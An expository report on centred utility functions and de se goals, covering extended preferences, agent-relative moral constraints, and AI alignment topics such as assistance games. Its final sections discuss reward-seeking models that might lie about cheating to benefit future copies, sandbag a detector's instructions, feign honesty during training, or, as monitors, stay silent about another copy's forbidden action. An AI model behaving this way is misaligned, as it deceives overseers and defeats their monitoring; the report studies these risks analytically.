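Let c be 100 and e be 10, and use logarithms to base 10. U then rises from 1.25 at age 25 to 1.5 at 50. Dividing U by t/100 gives a function that ranks combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way at any given age, but falls from 5 at 25 to 3 at 50. Both functions describe how age causes her preferences, and neither shows whether she would rather be old.

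The same is true of a function that includes every cause of people's extended preferences. It could be the same for everyone, because anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences. But it would contain a different ranking for each set of causes, and no ranking that everyone shares. Broome, for example, prefers an academic's life with an academic's values to a financial adviser's life with a financial adviser's values, because he values contributing to knowledge. He knows he would value this less if he were a financial adviser, but he compares the two lives using the values he has now.

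Broome also considers a second argument, one he finds in Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow. If I took on all of Ann's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for me as it is for her, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. Broome accepts this. But to conclude that we would all have the same preferences, we have to assume that each of us prefers whatever would be better for us. He denies that my preferring Ann's life to Bob's could make it better, and he doubts that everyone with rational and well-informed preferences would agree about such lives. He thinks he and the financial adviser have different values.

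Greaves and Lederman use a version of this example from Broome's later work, with an academic called Olga and a banker called Neil. We can use it to show why the disagreement matters to an impartial observer. Suppose a society of one academic and one banker can either fund universities or cut taxes, and Olga and Neil each judge it as an observer. The utilities are invented.

| Observer and policy | Being the academic | Being the banker | Average |
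|---|---|---|---|
| Olga: fund universities | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Olga: cut taxes | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Neil: fund universities | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Neil: cut taxes | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Olga chooses the universities and Neil chooses the tax cut, although both give equal weight to being the academic and being the banker. They agree that funding universities is better for the academic and that cutting taxes is better for the banker, and disagree only about how large the gains and losses are. The observer's method therefore gives each of them a ranking of societies, but the rankings match only if Olga and Neil compare the academic and the banker in the same way.

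Combining the observers' rankings into one is difficult. Adler considers a rule under which one life is at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it at least as high. If two observers strictly disagree, the rule leaves the lives incomparable. In their companion paper, Greaves and Lederman show that rules for combining extended preferences face a problem like the one in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about combining individual rankings into a social one. They recommend giving up the requirement that the comparison of two lives depend only on how observers rank those two.

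### Who decides what is good for Ann?

Harsanyi also held that observers should accept each person's own preferences about her own life. If Ann prefers living in world w to living in world z, everyone should prefer being Ann in w to being Ann in z. Greaves and Lederman show what can go wrong without this principle. Suppose Ann and Bob each prefer w to z for their own lives, but everyone would rather be Ann in z than Bob in w, and would rather be Bob in z than Ann in w. If we follow both people's preferences about their own lives and unanimous preferences, each person in this list is better off than the next: Ann in w, Ann in z, Bob in w, Bob in z, and Ann in w again.

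The circle appears even though each person's ranking is consistent. Ann would most like to be Bob in z, then Ann in w, then Ann in z, and last Bob in w. She thinks it would be better to be Bob in z than Bob in w, and Bob disagrees. Harsanyi's principle rules out such disagreements, but Greaves and Lederman see no reason to think people's preferences obey it. Olga, for example, may think so little of a banker's tastes that she would rather have them and be an academic than have them and be a banker, even though banking would satisfy them.

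One could require a rational observer's preferences to match the facts about which lives are better, wherever there are such facts. If observers can still disagree about different people's lives, most such lives will be incomparable, because a single rational dissenter prevents a comparison. If rationality instead requires all observers to agree, an observer's ideal preferences will depend on everyone else's, and might change if one other person had never existed. The theory also becomes circular, because rational preferences are supposed to determine which lives are better, but being rational partly means preferring the better lives.

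Greaves and Lederman conclude that those who identify well-being with the satisfaction of preferences should compare people's well-being without relying on extended preferences. One suggestion is to compare lives by their position in each person's own ranking. With only our three worlds to rank, Ann gives world 1 three points, world 3 two and world 2 one, while Bob gives world 2 three points, world 3 two and world 1 one. Every world averages two points, so the observer is indifferent between paradise for one person and tolerable lives for both. This method ignores how much better Ann and Bob each think paradise is. Greaves and Lederman also suggest treating the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, an approach they say has hardly been explored.

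Broome is sure that we can compare how well off different people are, and concludes instead that the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences. *Extended preferences* (Broome 1998) treats the failure of Harsanyi's approach as a refutation of the view that all our information about well-being comes from preferences. An observer who accepts this can still average over centres, but she must first know how good each life is.

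## A prohibition on one's own killing

Two gunmen are each about to kill an innocent stranger, and Ann can stop them only by killing a third innocent stranger herself. If she cares only about the number of killings, killing is worth −1 and refraining −2, so she should kill. Many people think she must not. They accept what moral philosophers call a constraint, a rule against some kind of act that applies even when breaking it would prevent more acts of that kind.

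Assigning a larger disutility to every killing doesn't produce a constraint. If each killing has a utility of −10, killing is worth −10 to Ann and refraining −20, so she should still kill. A killing by Ann has to count as worse than a killing by a gunman. Suppose a killing by the individual at the centre has a utility of −10 and a killing by anyone else has a utility of −1. With Ann at the centre, killing is worth −10 and refraining −2, so she should refrain. The same function applies to the gunmen. With one of them at the centre, a killing by him has a utility of −10, so he should put down his gun.

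### Killing today to avoid killing tomorrow

Now suppose there are no gunmen, but Ann knows that she will fly into a rage tomorrow and kill two people unless she kills one person today. All the killings would be hers, so killing today is worth −10 and refraining is worth −20. By this function she should kill. That is right if she aims to commit as few killings as possible over her life, but people usually take "do not kill" to rule out today's killing whatever she will do tomorrow.

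To represent it, we have to use the time in the centre (w, i, t). A killing that i commits at t lowers utility by 10, and every other killing lowers utility by 1, including those that i commits at other times.

| Choice | Every killing costs 1 | 10 for any killing by me | 10 for a killing by me now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, or let two gunmen kill one each | Kill (−1 against −2) | Refrain (−10 against −2) | Refrain (−10 against −2) |
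| Kill one today, or kill two tomorrow | Kill (−1 against −2) | Kill (−10 against −20) | Refrain (−10 against −2) |

"Now" has to cover all the effects of the present act. If Ann plants a bomb today and it kills people tomorrow, she kills them by what she does today, so each death should lower the utility by 10.

When t is tomorrow, the function reverses its ranking of the two worlds. The world in which Ann killed one person the day before is worth −1, and the world in which she kills two is worth −20. Tomorrow she will therefore wish she had killed today, much as she came to prefer the earlier reward when day 10 arrived. But tomorrow she can also refrain, which is worth 0, so she should refrain on both days. Nobody would then die, and the conflict arises only because she knows she will break the rule.

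With these figures, the prohibition no longer holds if killing one person would prevent eleven killings by others, since −10 is better than −11. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, calls such a rule a threshold constraint, as opposed to an absolute one. No finite negative value can represent an absolute constraint, because enough killings by others would always outweigh it. James Dreier's solution, quoted by Brown (2011) in *Consequentialize This*, is to give the forbidden act "lexically prior" weight. Ann then compares her own present killings first and counts other people's only to break a tie. If she applies this to probabilities, even a tiny chance of killing someone outweighs any number of killings by others, so she is forbidden to drive to warn the victims of a massacre in case she runs somebody over.

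### Different aims for different people

Parfit called a moral rule agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aim and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. In Hammerton's example, "each agent must not tell lies" gives Akira the aim that Akira tells no lies and Mia the aim that Mia tells no lies, while "minimise lying" gives them both the same aim. Akira and Mia could follow the first rule with the same centred utility function and still disagree about which worlds are better, as Ann and Bob did when each had the goal "my welfare".

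Duties to one's family are agent-relative too. Hammerton describes a father, Kimbo, who has one dose of antivenom. His daughter needs all of it, while two other children could each survive on half. Many people think he should save his daughter, even though giving the dose away would let two other sets of parents save their children.

Some philosophers have tried to derive constraints from an aim that everyone shares. They suggest that killing to prevent killings is a distinct kind of act, and that everyone should give priority to minimizing such acts. This would explain why Ann may not kill to stop the gunmen. Hammerton objects that the shared aim doesn't cover a choice between two other killings. Suppose Ann can prevent either herself or Bob from killing someone in revenge, but not both. The constraint requires her to prevent the killing she would commit. The shared aim gives her no reason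 to choose that one, because neither killing would be a means of preventing others.

Amartya Sen made room for constraints differently, by letting the correct ranking of worlds depend on who is evaluating them. Hammerton credits Sen's article *Rights and Agency* (1982) with the first version of consequentialism to do this. (Consequentialism is, roughly, the view that an act is right if no available act has a better outcome.) Sen's evaluator-relative rankings correspond to the rankings at different centres. The world in which Ann kills is the worse one relative to Ann and the better one relative to a bystander who counts killings.

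Such a ranking need not be a matter of opinion. Sen argued that moral values can depend on position and still be objective, as long as the evaluation from a given position does not depend on who makes it. The bystander can then agree that it would be wrong for Ann to kill, since the ranking relative to her determines what she should do, and still think, from his own position, that things would have gone better if she had killed.

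The numbers in this kind of ranking do not measure welfare. If one of the gunmen is about to shoot Ann, she may be better off if she kills, even though her killing is the worse outcome relative to her. Deigan (2019), in *Rational Partiality and Objective Value*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that one centred world is better than another. It may mean that w is better from i's perspective than w′ is from j's, which he compares with Sen's view, or that it is better to be i in w than j in w′. The prohibition on killing requires the first reading, while Harsanyi's impartial observer requires the second.

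Dreier has also explored a single ranking of properties, such as the property of killing someone, instead of a separate ranking for each person. As Brown quotes him, the general method is to count whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise is itself a bad consequence. For an agent-relative theory, the feature has to be breaking a promise oneself, which is a property. Dreier (1993) concluded in *Structures of normative theories* that the distinction between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories deserves more attention than the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

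Schwarz argues in *Centred propositions and agent-relative value* that a single ranking of this sort describes such theories better than Sen's many rankings. A theory that forbids killing ten people to prevent eleven killings makes the same demand of everyone, but this is hard to see if its values differ from one person to the next. The problem goes away if value attaches to properties, so that being truthful is good and killing innocent people is bad, whoever has the property.

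Schwarz adds that the haecceitist's way of avoiding centres, which worked for Lingens as long as he knew who he was, does not work here. A moral theory that replaced "that I do not kill" with a list of named people would again have a different basic value for each person.

### Howard's first-person outcomes

A single ranking of whole worlds can't produce constraints for several people at once. Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, shows this with a case of Mark Schroeder's in which Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill one person to stop the other two from each killing one. If it is wrong for Hans to kill, two killings by Franz and Jens must be better than one by Hans. An extra killing always makes things worse, so one killing by Hans is better than one each by Hans and Franz. It follows that

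Franz and Jens kill > Hans and Franz kill,

where ">" means "is better than". The same argument applied to Jens gives

Hans and Franz kill > Jens kills > Franz and Jens kill,

which contradicts the first result.

The usual solution is to replace "better" with "better relative to Hans" and "better relative to Jens". Critics reply that this gives up the idea that made consequentialism attractive, that it is never wrong to do what is best. If "better relative to Hans" means "better for Hans", the theory is a kind of egoism. If it means something else, the critics say they have no prior understanding of what it means.

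Howard keeps the ordinary meaning of "better" but changes what people are comparing. On his view, the outcomes that matter morally are the ones an agent expects, as the agent thinks of them. In his example, Lois Lane has one phone call left and doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She assigns a utility of 10 to Superman's coming and 1 to Clark's, and is 99 per cent sure that whoever she calls is the one who will come. Calling Superman has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, and calling Clark has one of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. She should therefore call Superman, although the same man would come either way.

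When Hans thinks "I kill" and Jens thinks "Hans kills", they likewise have different outcomes in mind, though the event is the same. Howard assumes that only Hans can think the first thought, so this outcome is never among Jens's or Franz's options. He then gives everyone the same ranking, in which "I kill" is worse than killings by any two other people. By this ranking, all three men should refrain from killing. The contradiction disappears because "Jens kills" is now two outcomes, and only the one Jens would describe with "I" is worse than two killings by others.

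Howard calls this view de se consequentialism. To explain how it differs from giving each person their own ranking, he imagines two friends at lunch, one of whom orders soup and the other a sandwich. They might have different standards for what is good to order, or they might share a standard but have different menus, one with only soups and the other with only sandwiches. Sen's evaluators have different standards, while on Howard's view Hans and Jens share a standard but have different options. Howard admits that the two descriptions are closely related formally, but he thinks only his preserves the idea that one may always do what is best.

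A bystander, Klaus, thinks it better for Jens to kill one person than for Hans and Franz to kill two. Since everyone shares one ranking, the view has the odd consequence that "I kill" must be worse than "Jens kills" even when Jens is the one thinking "I". A natural objection is that an event can't be worse merely because of how someone thinks of it. Howard replies that two paintings of one landscape can differ in beauty, and that outcomes, like paintings, have value of their own. This makes the view consistent, but it seems to locate the badness in Ann's thought about the killing, when she would more naturally say that it lies in what she would be doing to someone. Schwarz's view doesn't need such a reply, since Jens has the property of killing and Klaus does not.

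Howard nevertheless avoids centred worlds. He worries that some of them would have to be the worst of all, and that people might then have to kill to prevent them. The private outcome "I kill" avoids this problem because nobody else can ever face it. But anyone who knows who she is already has this protection with centred worlds, because the numbers at centres she has ruled out can't affect her choice. Howard leaves time out because he expects it to need similar treatment. Ann's rage supports this, since the worst outcome has to be "I kill now".

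### One ranking or many that fit

Brown gives a different reason for denying that a ranking of centred worlds yields a single good for everyone to pursue. Ann chooses among worlds centred on Ann, and Bob among worlds centred on Bob, so we can move all the worlds centred on Bob up or down the ranking relative to Ann's without changing what either should do. If one ranking fits a moral theory, many others fit it equally well. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories require each of us to maximise something different. He considers the reply that two runners share the goal of winning even though different results would satisfy them, but he thinks it fails once we try to specify the ranking.

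His argument assumes that everyone knows who they are and what each act will lead to. Suppose Ann and Bob are each driving towards a pedestrian, and a remote control can stop only one of the cars. The driver holding it has lost her memory and has a credence of 0.6 that she is Ann. The table compares the original function with one that multiplies every value at Bob's centres by 10. Both functions rank the options the same way in every choice, including choices between gambles, for anyone who is certain of being Ann or certain of being Bob.

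| Act | Original function | Bob's values multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Ann's car | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−10) = −4.6 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−100) = −40.6 |
| Stop Bob's car | 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−1) = −6.4 | 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−10) = −10 |

Under the original function, she should stop Ann's car, which is more likely to be her own. Under the other, she should stop Bob's, because a killing by Bob is ten times as bad for him as a killing by Ann is for her. A prohibition that applies equally to everyone rules out that difference, so the comparison between centres matters after all. Howard reports that Dreier has used similar cases to argue that a single ranking of properties contains more information than a separate ranking for each person, and that the extra information is worth having.

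A rule containing a name does even worse. In one of Howard's examples, a man accepts that it is always wrong for the person who wrote a certain article to kill, but doesn't know that he wrote it. When he seems to face a choice between killing someone and having the writer do it, he infers that he may kill.

### Whether the numbers explain anything

We set the badness of "a killing by me now" at 10 by adjusting the function until it matched the prohibition. Critics suspect that we could do this for any rule. In that case "do whatever has the best outcome" would exclude nothing, and we would only be using the numbers to record verdicts reached in some other way. As Brown puts it, the claim that an act is right if and only if it maximises the good would mean only that an act is right if and only if it is right.

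Brown answers that some rules can't be turned into rankings. Suppose Ann is driving and can't stop. She will kill two people if she goes straight and one if she swerves. The centred function assigns −20 to going straight and −10 to swerving, so by that ranking she should swerve. Someone who holds that killing is wrong in every possible situation may say that both acts are wrong. No ranking can reproduce this verdict, because at least one of a finite number of options is always best or tied for best, and consequentialism permits the best.

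Brown's other example is a theory that permits any act producing at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the theory permits 100, which is above the required 96, and forbids 80. If an option producing 60 replaces the one producing 120, the theory permits both 100 and 80. A single ranking would have to place the option with 100 above the one with 80 to fit the first choice, but level with it to fit the second. Adding a centre doesn't help, because the person and the time may be the same in both choices.

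A defender could count the available options as part of the outcome, so that producing 80 when one could have produced 120 is a different outcome from producing 80 when one could not. Defenders of consistent choice responded in the same way to Sen's example of the comfortable chair. This change can allow a ranking to represent the theory, but the objection then returns, because a method that may redescribe outcomes whenever a ranking fails rules out very little. Brown's limits hold only if the description of the worlds stays fixed.

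A ranking of outcomes may fit a moral rule without explaining it. Brown defines consequentialism as the claim that the right acts are always the ones with the best outcomes, which leaves open whether they are right for that reason. He treats "the good" as a name for whatever we ought to maximise, as chemists once used "phlogiston" for whatever burning bodies gave off. This makes it easier to translate other theories into consequentialist terms, but such a translation can't explain why Ann should not kill.

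Howard accepts part of this. He asks what someone who accepts both the prohibition and consequentialism must believe about value, and does not derive the prohibition from an independently plausible claim about value. He adds that the translation can still help answer an objection. If it is better for one person to die than two, a constraint can look like mere rule worship. His consequentialist can reply that it is not better if Ann has to do the killing herself. But this reply relies on the ranking that the critic wants justified.

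His stronger reply is that the critic's own theory has the same gap. On a theory of duties, it is always wrong for you yourself to kill, and on a theory of reasons, you never have most reason to. Both theories treat a killing by Ann as special from her own point of view, as the centred function does by assigning it a disutility of 10. None of the three yet explains why an impartial morality should let her treat it that way. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, thinks consequentialists can do better here than their rivals if they combine agent-relative rankings with a Kantian account of value. On his approach, the account of value has to supply the explanation, and the ranking only shows which acts follow from it.

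## Giving a machine someone else's goal

Jessica Taylor, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems goals that suit the people they serve), uses an example about food to explain why it can be hard to give one agent's goal to another. Alice wants good food in her own stomach, but Bob has no natural interest in what is in hers. He can satisfy his own want by eating the food, but to satisfy Alice's he has to give it to her.

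Suppose an engineer wants a kitchen machine to pursue Alice's goal. Let u(w, i) be 1 if i ends up with good food in its stomach in w, and 0 if not. The machine's hopper counts as a stomach. Alice, Bob and the machine all have empty stomachs, and there is only one meal.

| Who gets the meal | Value with the machine at the centre | Value with Alice at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 1 | 0 |
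| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 |

If the engineer copies u unchanged, the machine evaluates it at its own centre and keeps the meal for itself. If nothing in the machine counted as a stomach, every outcome would be worth 0 and it would have no reason to cook. If the engineer instead fixes the centre at Alice, the machine feeds Alice. The new function is v(w, i) = u(w, Alice) for every i, which turns Alice's de se goal into a de re one.

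When the function also includes a time, the engineer should fix only the individual. Alice wants food whenever she is hungry. If the engineer also fixes t at noon on installation day, the machine's utility will depend only on whether Alice had food in her stomach at that moment. The engineer should use v(w, i, t) = u(w, Alice, t), so that the time at the centre advances with the machine's clock.

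### Pointing at Alice

The formula contains Alice herself, but the engineer can only write down something that picks Alice out, such as her name. Suppose the machine stores "Alice Brown" and looks up the address in the town directory. If the directory lists only a different Alice Brown, the machine will deliver every meal to that woman instead.

A description such as "whoever gives the orders" avoids the directory and picks out Alice as long as she is at the controls. If a burglar uses them, the machine feeds the burglar. If the machine can send commands through the same controls, the description may come to fit the machine itself, which would then go back to filling its own hopper.

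The description also lets the machine choose whom to serve. Suppose Alice is hungry, a meal has a 0.6 chance of reaching her, and Bob has now eaten elsewhere. Instead of cooking, the machine could hand the controls to Bob.

| Act | Serving whoever gives the orders in the outcome | Serving whoever gives the orders now |
|---|---|---|
| Cook for Alice | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hand the controls to Bob | 1 | 0 |

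In the first column, the machine maximises u(w, r(w)), where r(w) is the person who gives the orders in w. It can raise this value by finding a new master who is already satisfied. In the second column, it maximises u(w, r(c)), where c is the centred world in which it is now deliberating. Ann had to separate c from w in the same way to judge a world in which she never existed. Using r(c) removes the machine's reason to hand the controls to Bob, but if the burglar is at the controls when the machine first applies the description, it will keep serving the burglar.

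The engineer could instead use a causal link and tell the machine to serve the person whose behaviour it learned from. But if the machine learned Alice's tastes from a wristband, and her sister wore the wristband for the first week, it will feed the sister. The causal link also fails to pick out one person if someone duplicates Alice afterwards, because the machine's information comes equally from both women's pasts.

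A manufacturer that sells a thousand of these machines doesn't want them all to feed Alice, so it would rather give them all the same function, v(w, i, t) = u(w, the owner of i, t). This goal is again de se, because each machine serves "my owner". Two machines with this function may compete for the last loaf in the shop, just as Ann and Bob competed for paradise. If someone copies one machine's memory into a second body and sells it, the copy will serve its new owner. That suits a kitchen appliance but not a machine meant to look after Alice for life.

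### A theory of translation

Taylor claims nobody has worked out a general theory of such translations. She would model one on the theory of relativity, which has rules for converting a position or velocity from one observer's frame of reference to another's. A "semantic theory of relativity" would do the same for meanings, including what "my stomach" refers to and what someone finds beautiful.

The food example is easy because the engineer can see where "me" occurs in Alice's goal. If Alice wants to live among beautiful things, the engineer has to change "beautiful to me" into "beautiful to Alice", and the machine then needs a model of Alice's taste. If it used its own taste instead, it would make a mistake similar to that of a Harsanyi-style observer who imagines Ann's silent paradise with Bob's ears. Taylor expects the translation to get harder the more a goal depends on the details of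 the other mind.

Watching Alice also does not show which parts of her goal refer to "me", because as long as she is certain who she is, she makes the same choices whether she wants food for herself or food for Alice. The machine could compare her with Bob, who brings food to his own mouth and not to hers, and infer that people's appetites are de se. But it would have to do this for every part of a person's goals, including those on which people differ.

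Taylor treats the difference between human and machine concepts as a separate problem. Alice's idea of food may not match any category the machine uses, although Taylor thinks training on human language might bring the two closer together. One way to avoid both problems would be to enhance people and let them pursue the goals they already have. An enhanced Alice would already want food for herself, so that goal would not need translating, but everyone else would depend on her altruism.

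Phil Goetz, another writer on AI, argues that the reference to oneself matters especially if a machine learns its values by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. A machine using this method would learn that humans care a great deal about human suffering, and could explain that concern in several ways.

| Explanation of human concern | Whom the machine cares about if it adopts the same concern |
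|---|---|
| De re: people care about humans in particular | Humans |
| De dicto: people care about whatever has certain features | Anything with those features, perhaps machines more than humans |
| De se: people care about "us" | Machines |

Goetz considers the de se explanation the most likely. The de re explanation makes it a coincidence that people picked their own species out of all those on Earth. Under the de dicto explanation, people look for different features in different matters, yet humans always turn out to have them. The de se explanation needs no coincidence, and Goetz thinks evolutionary theory requires that explanation. A machine that correctly understood human values and then adopted them would therefore care about machines.

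This conclusion depends on how the machine adopts Alice's goals. It could explain her behaviour by a de se goal and still apply that goal at her centre. Goetz considers a similar repair, replacing every "us" in a copy of human values with "humans", and doubts that the copy would work like the original. He thinks values are part of a network of beliefs that support one another. If the belief "this is good for us" supports a value, replacing "us" with "humans" removes that support, and the machine might hold the value as rigidly as a fanatic. He leaves open whether some adjustment could compensate, but suspects that only a learning process could find it.

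Goetz bases all this on argument, without any experiment. "Us" does not have to mean machines. In *Primitive Self-Ascription*, Holton found it hard to express "we" in Lewis's theory because it leaves open which group is meant. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems conceive of themselves, suggests, though only as a suspicion, that an AI whose collective identity included humanity might reliably support human flourishing. "Us" would then cover Alice as well as the machine.

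### A robot that should not want coffee

The idea of evaluating a goal at the other person's centre dates back to at least 2016, when Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that a robot could learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. They therefore gave the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward and let it learn what the human finds rewarding.

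Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a game for two players. The human knows a quantity θ describing what she wants, while the robot has only probabilities for θ. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the human's action and b is the robot's. In this report's terms, the human's reward function gives the utility at both centres, so the robot gains nothing by drinking the coffee itself. They prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ.

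Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth only 1, but a robot that takes this as a sign of nearly equal preferences will make 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people behave as if no robot were there, so it can't account for this kind of signal.

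For years afterwards, researchers could solve these "assistance games" only in very small settings, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Their method predicts what the human will do and what will earn reward, and uses these predictions to search for good actions. They compared it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, in tests with a simulated human.

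| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It could also learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other blocks above it.

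These experiments show that a machine can be useful while it is still unsure what someone wants. They do not test the coffee problem, because the players' goal is for a certain house to stand, and a house has the same value at either player's centre. The set-up also fixes which player is the human, so the assistant never has to find Alice. Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying the approach to language models in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. In their view, the usual method's weakness is that a model could earn a high rating by fooling the rater.

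### Preferences without labelled agents

In an assistance game, the designer has already identified the human. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) starts instead from a physical world in which nobody has marked out the agents. This world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change at each step by a fixed rule. A structure is a pattern of states on particular cells.

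To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld asks what goal someone who chose to put it there would probably have had. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for inferring causes from evidence, gives

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

Here str@i means that the structure exists at step i, and u is a utility function over complete histories of the world. P(str@i | u) is high if a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure rather than others. P(u) is higher for simpler goals. The structure's welfare is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. If one goal has a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 10 in the actual history, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 0, the structure's welfare is 9. A utilitarian should maximise the sum of welfare over all structures and steps.

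Identical structures are a problem because u ranks whole histories and has no centre. Suppose the same pattern appears on the same cells at steps 5 and 9. If the formula left out the step, both would have the same utility functions, and the pattern at step 5 could not want happiness for itself without wanting it equally for the pattern at step 9. Oesterheld solves this by including the step, i, in the evidence, so the two can have different goals. Since the cells already specify a place, each structure is now marked by a point in space and time, as Quine's cat was.

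The solution replaces "my happiness" with "the happiness of the pattern on these cells at step 5". This may conflict with the preference for simple goals, since a larger step number takes more symbols to write. Other things being equal, a pattern at step 7,346,219 would get less credit for self-interest than an identical one at step 5.

Oesterheld considers an alternative in which identical structures share a utility function, but each applies it only to the part of history that begins when it comes into existence. He objects that an agent's choice may be linked to the past, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box based on its forecast of that choice. A centred utility function would avoid both difficulties, because it could give every copy of the pattern the same short goal, "that I be happy", and still take the whole of history into account.

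In its present form, the method can't guide a real machine. Oesterheld notes that the formula can't be computed even in theory, and that applying it to our world would require information about every particle. Trivial structures with trivial preferences might also dominate the total. An engineer who wanted to help only Alice would still have to specify which structure is Alice.

### Which "me" gets the reward?

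In reinforcement learning, developers score what a language model does and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write a utility function for the finished model. A model trained this way might come to pursue the score for its own sake. Its goal would then be "reward for me", and what it pursued would depend on what "me" covers.

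On a narrow reading, "me" covers the current episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode need not match a conversation. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the check is a new episode, and if several conversations share one reward, they form a single episode. On a wide reading, "me" covers every model that runs on the same weights. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith had already discussed how a model might acquire goals that extend beyond the rewarded episode.

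Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task, and developers now reward it separately for reporting honestly whether it cheated. An honest report earns a reward of 1 and a false one earns 0.6. But a false report keeps the trick secret, so other copies of the model will earn an extra 0.2 from it in each of ten later episodes.

| What "reward for me" covers | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
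| This episode | 1 | 0.6 |
| All models with the same weights | 1 | 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.6 |

The main argument for expecting the narrow goal is that training would penalise the wide one in such cases. A model that gave the false report would lose 0.4 in the episode being scored, so training would make that behaviour less likely. The same would happen to a model that neglected its own part of a shared program to help another copy, if each part had its own reward. But if episodes cannot affect one another, the two goals lead to the same behaviour and training cannot favour either. A capable model with the wide goal might also give honest reports during training to keep its goal intact, and pursue that goal afterwards.

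The argument for the wide goal starts with what a model learns before reinforcement learning. Human writing usually refers to an AI system by one name, as if it were a single individual, and developers try to give it a stable character across all conversations. If the model has already formed an idea of itself from these influences, "me" may mean the weights, or everything that has its name.

One experiment offers weak support for the wide goal. Researchers trained a model that exploited flaws in its scoring, then asked it for instructions to help a detector catch such behaviour. The model deliberately wrote poor ones, although nobody would use the detector in the current episode. The AI safety researcher Alex Meinke infers that the model wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily, and calls this mild evidence. The researchers built the model specifically to show this kind of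 cheating, so it may be a poor guide to what ordinary training produces.

Meinke questions two arguments for expecting "indexical" goals, meaning goals confined to the current run. The first is based on how models acquire characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Meinke replies that an argument from the initial training could equally favour goals about something in the real world, beyond the current run, and cites the experiment in support.

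The second is the argument from interacting episodes. Meinke finds it plausible when agents compete, but thinks training has the opposite effect when an agent hands parts of a task to copies of itself, or continues from a summary after its working memory fills up. The agent then has a reason to identify with the copies, or with the agent that wrote the summary. He expects present-day training to include much more of this than of competition between agents.

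Meinke cites no experiment for this second objection, and Redwood's definition of an episode complicates it. If an agent and its copies receive the same reward for a finished task, they belong to one episode. An agent that cares only about that episode will help those copies as readily as one that cares about every copy. The two goals lead to different choices only when a copy outside the episode needs help. Similarly, Ann's choices revealed whether she wanted "my welfare" or "Ann's welfare" only when she was unsure who she was.

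"Reward for all models with my weights" is still a de se goal in the sense used here, because "my weights" refers to different weights for a different model. Copies with the same weights all rank the worlds in the same order, because the phrase refers to the same weights for each of them.

Once developers release a model, there may be no reward, and the narrow goal then has the same problem as Ann's welfare in a world where she never existed. Redwood Research suggests that the model might act as if it were still in training, however unlikely this seems. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to being in training, where careful work would earn a reward of 1 and careless work 0.2. If it leaves out the cases without a reward and rescales the probabilities of the rest, it compares 1 with 0.2, as it would if it were certain it was in training. If it doesn't rescale, it compares 0.01 with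 0.002, so a slight preference for something else could decide what it does. It is unknown whether training would produce the first kind of model or the second.

### What one copy would do for another

Developers may use one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that cares only about its own episode will report the other copy for attempting a forbidden action if it expects a reward for reporting, because it gains nothing from the other copy's success. Redwood expects this to hold until the attacks are too subtle for developers to recognise, since a correct report might then earn nothing. A monitor that cares about all copies may stay silent, because a report could lead developers to retrain or withdraw the model, reducing the other copies' reward.

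This is the same as the difference between "my welfare" and "total welfare" for Ann and Bob. Copies with the narrow goal share a utility function but rank the worlds differently. Copies with the wide goal also share a ranking, so they have no conflict to bargain over.

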